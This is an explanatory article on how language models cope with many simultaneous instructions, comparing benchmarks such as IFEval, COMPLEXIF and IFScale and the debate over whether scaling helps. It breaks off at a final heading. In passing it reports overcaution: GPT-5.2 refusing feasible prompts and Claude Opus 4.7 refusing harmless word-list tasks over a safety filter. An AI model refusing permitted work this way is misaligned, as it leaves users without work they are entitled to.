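# How language models handle many instructions and added context in one prompt, and whether scaling helps

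## Instructions, context and how success is counted

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and people now put a lot into one prompt, including rules about form and tone, documents to consult, examples and earlier turns of a conversation. Models that follow a single instruction nearly every time tend to miss some when a prompt contains many. They also become less accurate when the prompt contains a lot of other text, whether or not that text is relevant to the task. Researchers disagree about whether these problems go away in larger and newer models, and some doubt that the usual tests measure a limit of the model.

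### A prompt with eight rules

Take a shop that sells kitchen appliances online and uses a language model to answer its customers. The shop's developer writes a system message, which is standing text that reaches the model ahead of anything a customer types:

1. Answer in English.
2. Use at most 120 words.
3. Include exactly three bullet points.
4. Mention the phrase "proof of purchase".
5. Do not use exclamation marks.
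6. End with "Can I help with anything else?"
7. Keep a warm but professional tone.
8. Rely only on the warranty booklet.

Below this, the shop's software pastes in the nine-page booklet. The customer's question follows: "My kettle stopped heating after 14 months. Will you replace it?"

Each of the eight rules is an *instruction*, a requirement that the answer must meet (many papers say "constraint"). The *instruction count* is the number of instructions that apply to a single answer. The customer's question sets the task, and the remaining text is *context*. Here the context is the booklet, but in other prompts it can include worked examples or earlier conversation. A *distractor* is text that does not help with the task and may mislead the model. For example, if the booklet had a page on toasters, which have a three-year warranty while kettles have a one-year warranty, that page would be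 a distractor.

Eight rules is a modest number for one prompt. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test set for AI agents (programs in which a model uses tools), average 1,723 words and about 11.9 instructions.

A few lines of code can decide whether an answer meets the first six rules by counting words, counting bullets or searching for the phrase. This is a *program check*. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from such instructions, and reports that even simple code can misjudge an answer. For example, one instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the exact match, and the program wrongly records a failure. IFEval therefore scores every answer twice. The strict check uses the original answer. The loose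 check tries eight versions (the original, bold marks stripped, first line dropped, last line dropped, and every combination of these changes) and accepts the answer if any version passes. The loose check produces some false passes, since dropping the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

No such code exists for rule 7. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction whose standard is unclear, and they left such instructions out of IFEval. Researchers who want to test tone, audience or faithfulness to a document ask people to grade the answers or use a *judge model*, a second language model that reads the instruction and the answer and returns yes or no. Judge models are cheap and can check far more of what users ask for than code can, but they make errors.

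An answer can pass every check on its form and still be factually wrong. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The scoring program counts the words but doesn't check whether the answer names the right builder. Most tests of context instead ask a question, add text to the prompt, and score whether the answer is correct.

What counts as one instruction is partly a convention. The ice-rink prompt also asks for a name, a location and a year, which IFEval doesn't count. A sample prompt in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) asks for an essay that includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and the paper counts this as a single instruction. IFScale, the test behind *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asks for up to 500 required words in a business report and counts each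 word separately, so it would count Vasileva's one instruction as three. The difference between a limit of "ten instructions" in one paper and "two hundred" in another may therefore be smaller than it appears.

### Two success rates

Suppose the shop collects ten answers, each with eight instructions to follow, and the model misses eight of the 80 instructions. The *per-instruction rate*, the share of single instructions that the answers meet, is 90%. The *all-instructions rate*, the share of answers that meet every instruction, depends on how the misses are spread. It can range from 90%, if all eight misses fall in one answer, to 20%, if each falls in a different answer.

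In symbols, take *m* prompts with *k* instructions each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer *i* meets instruction *j* and 0 if it does not. Then:

- per-instruction rate = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ
- all-instructions rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second line is 1 only when every *s* in it is 1, so one missed instruction gives the whole answer a score of zero. With one instruction per prompt, the two rates are equal. Papers use many names for these rates. Zhou and colleagues call them "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy, while Vasileva calls them "marginal" and "strict" satisfaction.

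Which rate matters depends on how the answer will be used. If another program has to read it, one broken format rule can make it useless, so the all-instructions rate is the better measure. A stray exclamation mark in a letter to a customer does very little harm, and in that case the all-instructions rate exaggerates the damage.

The link between the two is simple if misses are independent, that is, if missing one instruction makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. A model that meets each instruction with probability *p* then meets all *k* of them with probability *p* to the power *k*:

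| Chance of meeting each instruction | 3 instructions | 8 instructions | 10 instructions | 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99% | 90% |

If errors are independent, a model that follows each instruction 95% of the time will follow all ten instructions in a prompt about 60% of the time. With a hundred instructions, even 99% accuracy on each means it follows all of them only about 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of following all ten, it needs about 99% accuracy on each.

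Real instructions differ in difficulty, which the table doesn't reflect. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives success rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed, on instructions given one at a time. When asked, it always included a title, put the answer in quotation marks or avoided commas. It hit a specific character count 62% of the time, a sentence count 73% and a paragraph count 87%. Multiplying these rates suggests that a prompt with the three easy instructions should succeed every time, while one with the three hard ones should succeed about 39% of the time.

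The product rule applies to one model on one set of instructions, and it can fail on averages over several models. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve instructions. At eight instructions, the models met about 41% of single instructions and met all eight in 5.7% of answers. Vasileva finds the misses to be nearly independent, yet the product rule predicts that less than 0.1% of answers would meet all eight (0.41 to the power 8). Much of the gap can come from pooling strong models with weak ones. If half the answers came from a model that meets 80% of instructions and half from one that meets 2%, the average would still be 41%, but about 8% of answers would meet all eight, nearly all of them from the stronger model.

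The all-instructions rate can fall for two reasons as the count rises. *Accumulation* is the fall that comes only from having more chances to miss an instruction, as in the table. *Interference* is a fall in the chance of meeting one instruction because another is present. For example, a limit of 120 words may make it harder to fit in the bullets and the closing sentence. Under accumulation alone, the per-instruction rate stays flat. If it falls, either the instructions interfere or the longer prompts happened to contain harder instructions.

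### The first tests

Before 2023, researchers mostly graded answers for overall quality, by hand or with another model. Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that would give the same verdicts no matter who ran it. They listed 25 types of instruction that code can check, such as word counts, required words, forbidden words and all-lowercase text, and attached one to three at random to ordinary requests. Random combinations can clash, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to remove illogical prompts and vary the wording, then edited the results by hand. The final set had 541 prompts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed 83.6% of the instructions and met every instruction on 76.9% of the prompts. The figures for Google's much smaller PaLM 2 S were 55.8% and 43.1%.

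*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models cope as instructions accumulate, which IFEval was not designed to do. It starts with a plain request and adds one instruction per level, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Other series add requirements for style or format, or details of the user's situation. Code checks the closed tasks, and GPT-4 judges the open ones. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human experts' 88% of the time.

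GPT-4 followed every instruction on 84.7% of prompts at level one and 61.9% at level five. For LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the rate fell from 59.9% to 37.9%. GPT-4's per-instruction rate also fell, from 84.7% to 72.3%, and having more instructions to follow would not by itself lower that rate. This drop does not establish that the instructions interfered with one another, because the added ones may have been harder. GPT-4 also did slightly better at level four than at level three, so difficulty does not rise evenly from level to level.

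Both tests date from an earlier generation of models. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as near perfect on IFEval, and published scores support this. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. NVIDIA (2026) reports 96.6% for Google's Gemma 4 26B, which can run on a consumer graphics card.

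IFEval prompts contain at most three instructions, so there is little room for the share of instructions a model follows to differ from the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports that GPT-4.1 follows 91.1% of IFEval's instructions and follows every instruction in 87.8% of prompts. A near-perfect IFEval score is little evidence of how well a model handles a prompt with twelve instructions.

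A high IFEval score does not guarantee a high score on similar prompts. Dong and colleagues built groups of ten near-copies of each IFEval prompt. Some were reworded, some had a changed number ("around 450 words" for "at least 400"), and some had an extra instruction that the check does not cover. A model got credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models they tested, yet its score dropped by 18.3%, to about 78%. Gemma 4 26B scores 96.6% on IFEval but 77.8% on IFBench, a later benchmark with 58 new types of program-checked instruction. Dong and colleagues raise the possibility that some high IFEval scores come from familiarity with a public test.

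### What "scaling" can mean

GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval and GPT-5 scored 95.9% two years later, but several things changed at once in that time. The "scaling" that people credit for the gain can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In the narrowest sense, scaling means adding parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The effect of size is easiest to isolate by comparing small and large models of one family, since their developers train them in much the same way. Scaling can also mean using a newer model generation, which may differ in size, training data, training methods and more. Or it can mean more *reasoning*, the text a model writes for itself before answering, which takes extra computation each time.

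Xu and colleagues compared the effects of model size, reasoning and newer model generations on prompts in which one to three program-checked instructions arrive over the course of a conversation. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the rate of following all instructions from 14.8% to 22.2% with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on raised the 27-billion model's rate from 22.3% to 37.6% (the source gives both 22.2% and 22.3% for this model without reasoning). Its answers, including the reasoning, grew from about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 5,000. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved on Sonnet 4.5, the previous generation. Whether scaling appears to help therefore depends on which of these comparisons is used. The results are for particular models on one hard test, and each of the major laboratories has since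 released stronger models.

An easy test can hide the effect of model size. The Qwen team reports that the 4-billion-parameter model scores 89.8% on IFEval and that a version with about a hundred times as many parameters scores 92.6%.

The effects of a newer model generation and of reasoning are especially easy to confuse, because most leading models since late 2024 reason before they answer. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. When a 2026 model follows instructions better than a 2024 model, some of the gain may come from the reasoning text it writes before answering, and a user who turns reasoning off to save money may lose that gain.

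Researchers interpret these results in three ways. Xu and colleagues and Vasileva hold that following all instructions at once stays hard for larger models, because a stronger model follows single instructions more often, but its rate of following all of them still drops steeply as the number of instructions grows. Others argue that stronger models keep raising the number of instructions they can handle. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of IFScale in which the 2026 models began to lose track near 2,000 instructions, compared with 200 to 300 for models from a year earlier. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that the instruction counts both sides use do not measure a limit of the model, because adding requirements to the same text makes the task itself harder, and one cannot tell from a falling score whether the task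 became harder or the model was overloaded.

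## The view that joint compliance stays hard for larger models

On this view, as a single answer has to meet more instructions, a strong model's compliance falls about as fast as a weak one's, though from a higher starting level. If so, a developer with a long list of rules would be unwise to wait for the next model to fix the problem. Xu and colleagues, who published the COMPLEXIF benchmark in November 2026, make the most detailed case for this view.

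### How COMPLEXIF works

Xu and colleagues took requests from older test sets and had a language model remove every requirement about form, leaving only topics such as planning a three-day trip. Another model, playing the user, planned a conversation of four to ten user turns on each topic. They added one to three program-checked instructions from IFBench to these turns, with the first in the opening request and any others later. Each instruction applies until the end of the conversation, and only the last answer is scored.

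Randomly combined instructions may be impossible to meet together. To remove such cases, a strong model (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) played the assistant through the whole conversation and then tried the last answer up to eight times. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one try met every instruction. After some rebalancing, 1,245 tasks remained.

One of them is about a love poem. In the first turn, the user asks for an unquoted explanation after every quoted phrase. In the third, the user asks the model to start each sentence with the last word of the previous one. In the fourth, the user asks for a more "timeless and elegant" version and doesn't repeat either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

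A second set of 1,471 tasks covers requirements that code mostly cannot check, such as keeping up a persona or writing for a given audience. These tasks have a median of six instructions and a maximum of 20, and they went through the same eight-try filter. In one task, the system message tells the model that its knowledge of social media ends in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later trends. When asked what was popular in June 2024, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave confident advice without a warning. Three judge models graded each answer in this set, and the published scores are the averages of their grades.

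### Results with one, two and three instructions

Xu and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the tasks checked by a program, meeting every instruction 48.4% of the time, while the average was 25.1%. The table shows how often seven of the models met every instruction, and what share of its single-instruction rate each one kept when given three instructions.

| Model | 1 instruction | 2 instructions | 3 instructions | Share kept at 3 |
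|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 37% |

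The argument rests mainly on the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 follows a single instruction about twice as often as Qwen3.5 4B, yet both keep only a little over a third of that rate when they must follow three together. Apart from the two Gemini models, all twelve models keep between 26% and 38%, and the stronger ones have no clear advantage. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are, with few exceptions, "no more robust to accumulating constraints". Longer conversations did no measurable harm within this range, and the per-instruction rate did not fall as instructions were added (the average was 33.4% with one, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three). Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the accumulation of instructions.

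The two Gemini models, which are the exceptions, are also the strongest two on this test, and that counts against the view. There is another reason not to assume that better models would also keep only a third of their single-instruction success rate at three instructions. If misses were independent, a model that meets single instructions with probability *p* would meet all three with probability *p*³, and so keep a share of *p*². That share rises with *p*, from 3% for Qwen3 32B to 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, and would be 90% for a model that met single instructions 95% of the time. Every model did better than independence predicts, which Xu and colleagues attribute to misses clustering in tasks that are hard in all their parts. But a model with 95% on single instructions could fall to a third of that at three only if the instructions interfered badly with each other, and these results show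 no sign of that.

On the judged tasks, stronger models' pass rates fall less as instructions are added. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 84.2% of tasks with one to three instructions and 55.5% of those with 10 to 14, about two thirds of its starting rate. Qwen3.5 4B fell from 68.5% to 30.8%, less than half its starting rate. The average pass rate still drops from 75.7% with one to three instructions to 28.3% with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks have that many.

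### From 10 rules to 160

Three instructions are few compared with what developers put into a system message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each rule count, and code checked whether they followed every rule.

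| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 10 rules, the best model scores 35 points higher than the worst. At 80 rules the gap nearly disappears, because the five models together produced only four perfect essays out of 800. With more than 80 rules, they produced none. Changing the layout of the rules or their place in the prompt did not raise these near-zero rates. Eliav advises developers to redesign a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for instance by splitting the rules over several steps. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

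A rate of zero is possible even when a model obeys most of the rules. If misses are independent, a model that obeys each of 80 rules 95% of the time will obey all of them in 1.7% of essays (0.95 to the power 80), or two or three essays in 160. If none of the 160 is perfect, we can conclude little more than that the model obeyed fewer than about 95% of the rules. An essay that breaks four of 80 rules may still be perfectly usable.

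Accumulation doesn't explain the whole collapse, though. Claude Sonnet 5's score at 10 rules implies that it obeyed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it should have written perfect essays 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% of the time with 80, but it did so 24% of the time with 40 and never with 80. The added rules were not harder, since Eliav counts the five fixed ones as the difficult kind. Eliav also reports that the score at 80 rules stays at the floor even when only the fixed rules are scored, so the added word rules seem to have made those five harder to keep. Xu and colleagues did not find such interference with one to three instructions. It may arise here because dozens of required words have to fit into a short essay with a set number of words and paragraphs.

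### Tests with realistic prompts

Working products don't use prompts with 155 rules about single words, so tests built from real prompts are better evidence. The prompts in *AGENTIF* come from 50 working agents, including the coding tool Cursor. Some of the instructions apply only under a condition, and some specify how to call a tool. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the highest all-instructions rate, at 27.2%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest per-instruction rate, at 59.8%. Models met conditional instructions only 24% to 42% of the time. GPT-4o's per-instruction rate was 58.5%, compared with 87.0% on IFEval.

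These results support the claim that realistic prompts are hard, but they fit poorly with the explanation that small, independent misses add up. With about 12 instructions in the average prompt and a 60% success rate on each, independent misses would leave about 0.2% of answers perfect, but over a quarter were. The misses must have been concentrated in some of the prompts. The scoring also skips conditional instructions whose condition never arose, so fewer than 12 instructions often applied. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are little guide to how current models perform.

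More recent models do much better on single rules. *Harness-IF* (2026) tests 12 frontier models as coding agents under about 19 rules per run. Claude Opus 4.7 met 85.9% of the rules, but only 78.6% of those that go against models' default behavior. All 12 models did worse on such rules, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on which rules a prompt contains, not just how many. The rate of following all instructions can still collapse over a long coding session. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), another test of coding agents, it reached zero after six turns for most models, though it declined much less for the stronger ones.

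*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the best view of change over time, because others have run newer models on the same prompts. Human experts wrote 1,645 conversations, each with a checklist of what the last answer must do. The checklists average six items for instructions carried over from earlier turns, seven for single complex requests and ten for system messages. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. GPT-5 scored 77.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 74.7% and the older GPT-4.1 62.9%.

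By November 2026 the leading score was about nine points above GPT-5's. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.7%, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 85.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 84.2% in its *APEX Benchmarks*. Some of that gain may come from a change of judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the answers, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, and in COMPLEXIF switching judges changed a model's score by seven points on average.

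It is also unclear how much room models have left to improve, because judges' mistakes add up across a checklist as models' mistakes do. The average checklist has between seven and eight items. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of items would give a perfect model a score of about 86%, which is about what the leading models now score. No one has shown that the judge errs that often, but pairs of judges in Xu and colleagues' study disagreed on 5% to 7% of items. Some of the remaining 13% of failures may therefore be the judge's mistakes, so holders of this view can't simply count them all as evidence.

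### Objections

Critics can say that COMPLEXIF is hard because its makers selected hard tasks. Its filter removes impossible tasks but keeps many that even the filtering model nearly always fails, because a task passes if the model solves it at least once in eight tries. A task that the model solves one time in ten has a 57% chance of passing. In one analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36% were solved by none of the 14 tested models. The choice of filtering model also affects scores. Almost every model scored higher, by up to 12 points, on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 let through than on those that GPT-5.4 let through. After filtering, Xu and colleagues reduced the share of common instruction types and kept every task with a rare one. A type can be rare because strong models seldom follow it correctly, so this step probably made the set harder.

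All this makes the headline figure of 48.4% hard to interpret, but it affects the comparison between one, two and three instructions less. The filter also applied to combinations, and a model is more likely to fail eight times in a row on a hard combination than on a single instruction. The three-instruction tasks that remained are therefore probably easier than random ones, and without the filter, scores would probably have fallen more steeply as instructions were added.

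Another complaint is that program-checked instructions are fussy and unlike anything users want. Surge AI (2025) mocks an IFEval prompt that asks for a research proposal on language without commas or the letter "c", and argues that people rarely give the kinds of instructions that code can verify. Surge has an interest in this argument because its experts wrote the AdvancedIF prompts for Meta, but the criticism also applies to COMPLEXIF. One COMPLEXIF instruction asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never managed it in 369 attempts. Dropping those tasks raises scores by at most a point, but other instructions in the set are nearly as odd.

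Models met 90.6% of the ordinary instructions in the judged tasks, compared with 37.5% of the program-checked ones, so fussy instructions explain much of the low compliance. They don't explain why compliance falls as instructions are added, since that happens in both sets. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) share Surge's complaint, and for *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* they wrote business-style instructions for marketing emails and internal memos, with up to 20 per prompt. Compliance still varied with the number of instructions in the five models they tested.

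The objection I would expect from anyone who has watched these models improve is that a perfect-answer score hides steady progress.

With 80 rules, the share of perfect answers can hide steady improvement on individual rules. Raising the compliance rate on each rule from 90% to 95% lifts the share of perfect answers from 0.02% to 1.7%, a change barely detectable in a test of 160 essays. Going from 95% to 99% lifts it to 45%. A developer who looked only at perfect answers would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

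With shorter lists and more capable models, the stricter score instead makes the better model's advantage easier to see. On COMPLEXIF's judged tasks, Qwen3 32B met 86.6% of single instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.5%, a difference of about eight points. The difference grew to about 21 points, 55.4% against 76.5%, in the share of tasks where the model met every instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 still broke at least one instruction in nearly a quarter of the tasks.

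## The view that stronger models keep raising the limit

People who hold this view accept that every model starts to miss instructions when a prompt contains enough of them. They argue that this limit is rising so fast that advice about how many rules fit in a prompt goes out of date within a year. Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, makes the boldest practical claim, that developers who limited their instruction files to 200 items because of results from 2025 mostly no longer need to.

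### Why the limit could rise quickly

A model's limit can be defined as the number of instructions at which half of its answers follow every one. If the model misses each instruction independently with a small probability *e*, the limit is the *k* that solves (1 − *e*)ᵏ = ½, or roughly 0.69/*e*. The limit is about 14 instructions for a model that misses 5% of them, 69 for one that misses 1%, and 693 for one that misses 0.1%.

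So cutting the miss rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, even though a step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test with one instruction per prompt. Both camps can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how high the limit is and how fast it rises. The formula also assumes that *e* stays the same as the list grows. In practice *e* increases, so the formula overestimates the limit.

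### Hundreds of required words

Most of the evidence that the limit is rising fast comes from the IFScale benchmark, which Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues at Distyl AI introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* in July 2025. The model has to write a professional business report that contains every word on a list. The list runs from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10, and each model writes five reports for each list length.

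The words come from annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. Jaroslawicz and colleagues removed near-synonyms and kept the 500 words least predictable to a small language model. Code searches each model-written report for the exact words, so "accountable" does not count as "accountability". A model gets another try if it refuses, returns a bare list of words, or writes something that a judge model rates as incoherent.

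With 500 required words, the best of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of them. Accuracy declined in three ways as the number of words grew. Some models stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped. Others lost accuracy at a roughly constant rate. The weakest declined exponentially, losing most of their accuracy early and then levelling off at around 7% to 15%. The table gives the share of required words that eight of the models included.

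| Model | Decline | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | threshold | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | threshold | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | linear | 100% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | linear | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | linear | 100% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
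| GPT-4o | exponential | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | exponential | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | exponential | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

These rates are per instruction. If misses were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its 98.4% rate at 100 words, would include all 100 in its report only about one time in five.

Some newer models already do better than older ones. Asked to include 100 words, GPT-4o left out about half, while the newer GPT-4.1 left out fewer than one in twenty. But at 500 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its replacements, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The two threshold models both reason before they answer, but xAI's Grok 3 came within a point of o3 at 500 words without reasoning.

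o3's score falls steeply after 250 words, possibly because its reports are short. When the list had 500 words, its reports ran to only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. IFScale sets no maximum length, and a model that writes more has more room for the words. The test therefore measures how much a model writes as well as how well it keeps track of a list.

### The 2026 rerun

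In May 2026 Arize ran IFScale again. It first tested three models from the original study, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the original prompt and vocabulary. Their scores were within three points of the original results on short lists and within about ten points at 500 words, so a change in the setup is unlikely to explain the later results.

The newer models then included all 500 words. This is the best single result for the view, because a perfect score leaves no gap between the per-instruction rate and the all-instructions rate. A model that included each word 99% of the time would include all 500 in less than 1% of reports, so the newer models must miss far fewer than 1% of words at that length.

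Arize kept lengthening the lists to find where the models fail, eventually using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and left out nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. On very long lists, it sometimes began the report and then stopped with a note that the request was impractical, which is a reasonable objection when a coherent business report must include thousands of specified words.

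The other two models failed in more unusual ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts outright, which Arize attributes to a safety filter that reacts to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". After Arize removed the risky words and retried many times, Opus included about half the words in a 5,000-word list. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it tended to spend its whole output allowance on reasoning and write little or no report.

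Arize reports that the limit rose nearly tenfold in a year, to about 2,000 required words, but results vary widely between models. In 2025, o3 already included 97.8% of 250 required words. DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance starts to decline at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still includes 99% of 5,000. That leaves about 50 words missing, so the report would be unusable for someone who needed every word.

The exact breaking points warrant caution. Arize benefits commercially when developers build large, complicated agents and then need tools to check them. It also made only 56 calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro, 92 to GPT-5.5 and 120 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, including trial runs made while it was adjusting the vocabulary. Arize has published its code and data and hopes to write a formal paper, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

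The result at 500 words is much more reliable. In the original study, the three older models missed between 31% and 57% of the words at that length, and it is hard to attribute a gap that large to a small sample. It is less clear which ability improved. A report with thousands of required words has to be very long, so some of the gain probably comes from newer models being able to write longer answers.

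### Is including a word too easy?

An obvious objection is that including a required word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. Given one instruction at a time in *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time, far more often than it hit an exact sentence or character count. In Vasileva's test, the models included required words about 80% of the time, compared with an average of 43% across all kinds of instruction.

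Required words also interfere with each other very little when the report can be any length, because the model can work down the list and put a few words in each sentence. Eliav's essays were too short for that, and almost no answers were perfect by 80 rules, even though the models were as recent as those in Arize's rerun. Eighty rules are a different load in a short essay than in a long report, which is Kutomanov's complaint about instruction counts.

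A rule in a real system message can also require the model to notice whether a condition holds, as in "If the customer mentions an injury, stop and refer the case to a person." IFScale doesn't test this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to more complex instructions. Arize says its own results are evidence that long instruction files can work, but don't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in them.

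The objection shows that "5,000 words" should not be read as "5,000 rules", and it makes Arize's advice about instruction files look premature. But it does not undermine the trend, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did far worse than the newer models on the same easy task. To defend the claim that the limit is not rising, a critic would have to show that the gain disappears when the instructions get harder.

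### Generations compared on harder instructions

Vasileva's data suggest that it does not disappear, although Vasileva stresses that every model collapses. The test's 36 kinds of instruction include exact counts, ordering rules and banned letters, all of which code can check. The table shows the number of instructions at which each model's all-instructions rate first falls below half, and how its per-instruction rate changes between one instruction and eight.

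| Model | All-instructions rate falls below half at | Per-instruction rate with 1 | Per-instruction rate with 8 | Share kept at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6% | 24.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 84% |

These changes came quickly. According to Epoch AI's release dates, GPT-5.5 came less than five months after GPT-5.2 (going by the Pro versions), and Opus 4.7 came ten weeks after Opus 4.6. In both families, the last column jumps from one generation to the next. It would hold steady if newer models only started from a higher level and then fell just as fast. Opus 4.7 does no better than Opus 4.6 on a single instruction, so its whole advantage comes from prompts with several.

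These results bear directly on Xu and colleagues' case for the opposite view. Most of the models they tested succeeded only about a third as often with three instructions as with one. GPT-5.5 still followed all six instructions in at least half of its answers, so it kept more than half of its single-instruction success rate with twice as many instructions. The two tests use different instructions, so the comparison is loose. But the 14 models Xu and colleagues tested did not include GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Their finding that newer versions bring little improvement is based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which predate the jump in Vasileva's results.

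Two features of the test inflate that jump. About half of GPT-5.2's failures were refusals to attempt prompts that were possible, compared with 17% of GPT-5.5's. Across all instruction counts, GPT-5.2 met every instruction in 18.8% of its answers and GPT-5.5 in 64.2%. Excluding refusals raises these figures to roughly 32% and 68%, which narrows the gap from 45 points to about 37.

The Claude comparison is less reliable because it depends on how many tokens a model may produce. With an output limit of 4,096 tokens, Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of the 15 models, since its reasoning could use up the tokens before it finished the answer. With 16,384 tokens it ranked second, the result shown in the table. A developer who set the lower output limit might see no improvement over Opus 4.6.

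GPT-5.5's results also show that the simple formula greatly overstates how much the limit rises as models become more reliable on single instructions. GPT-5.5 misses 1.6% of single instructions, so the formula predicts a limit of about 43 instructions. Its actual limit was 7, because its miss rate rose to about 20% by the time it had eight instructions to follow. The same model included 500 required words without a miss but failed more than half the time on seven mixed instructions.

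### Instructions spread over a long document

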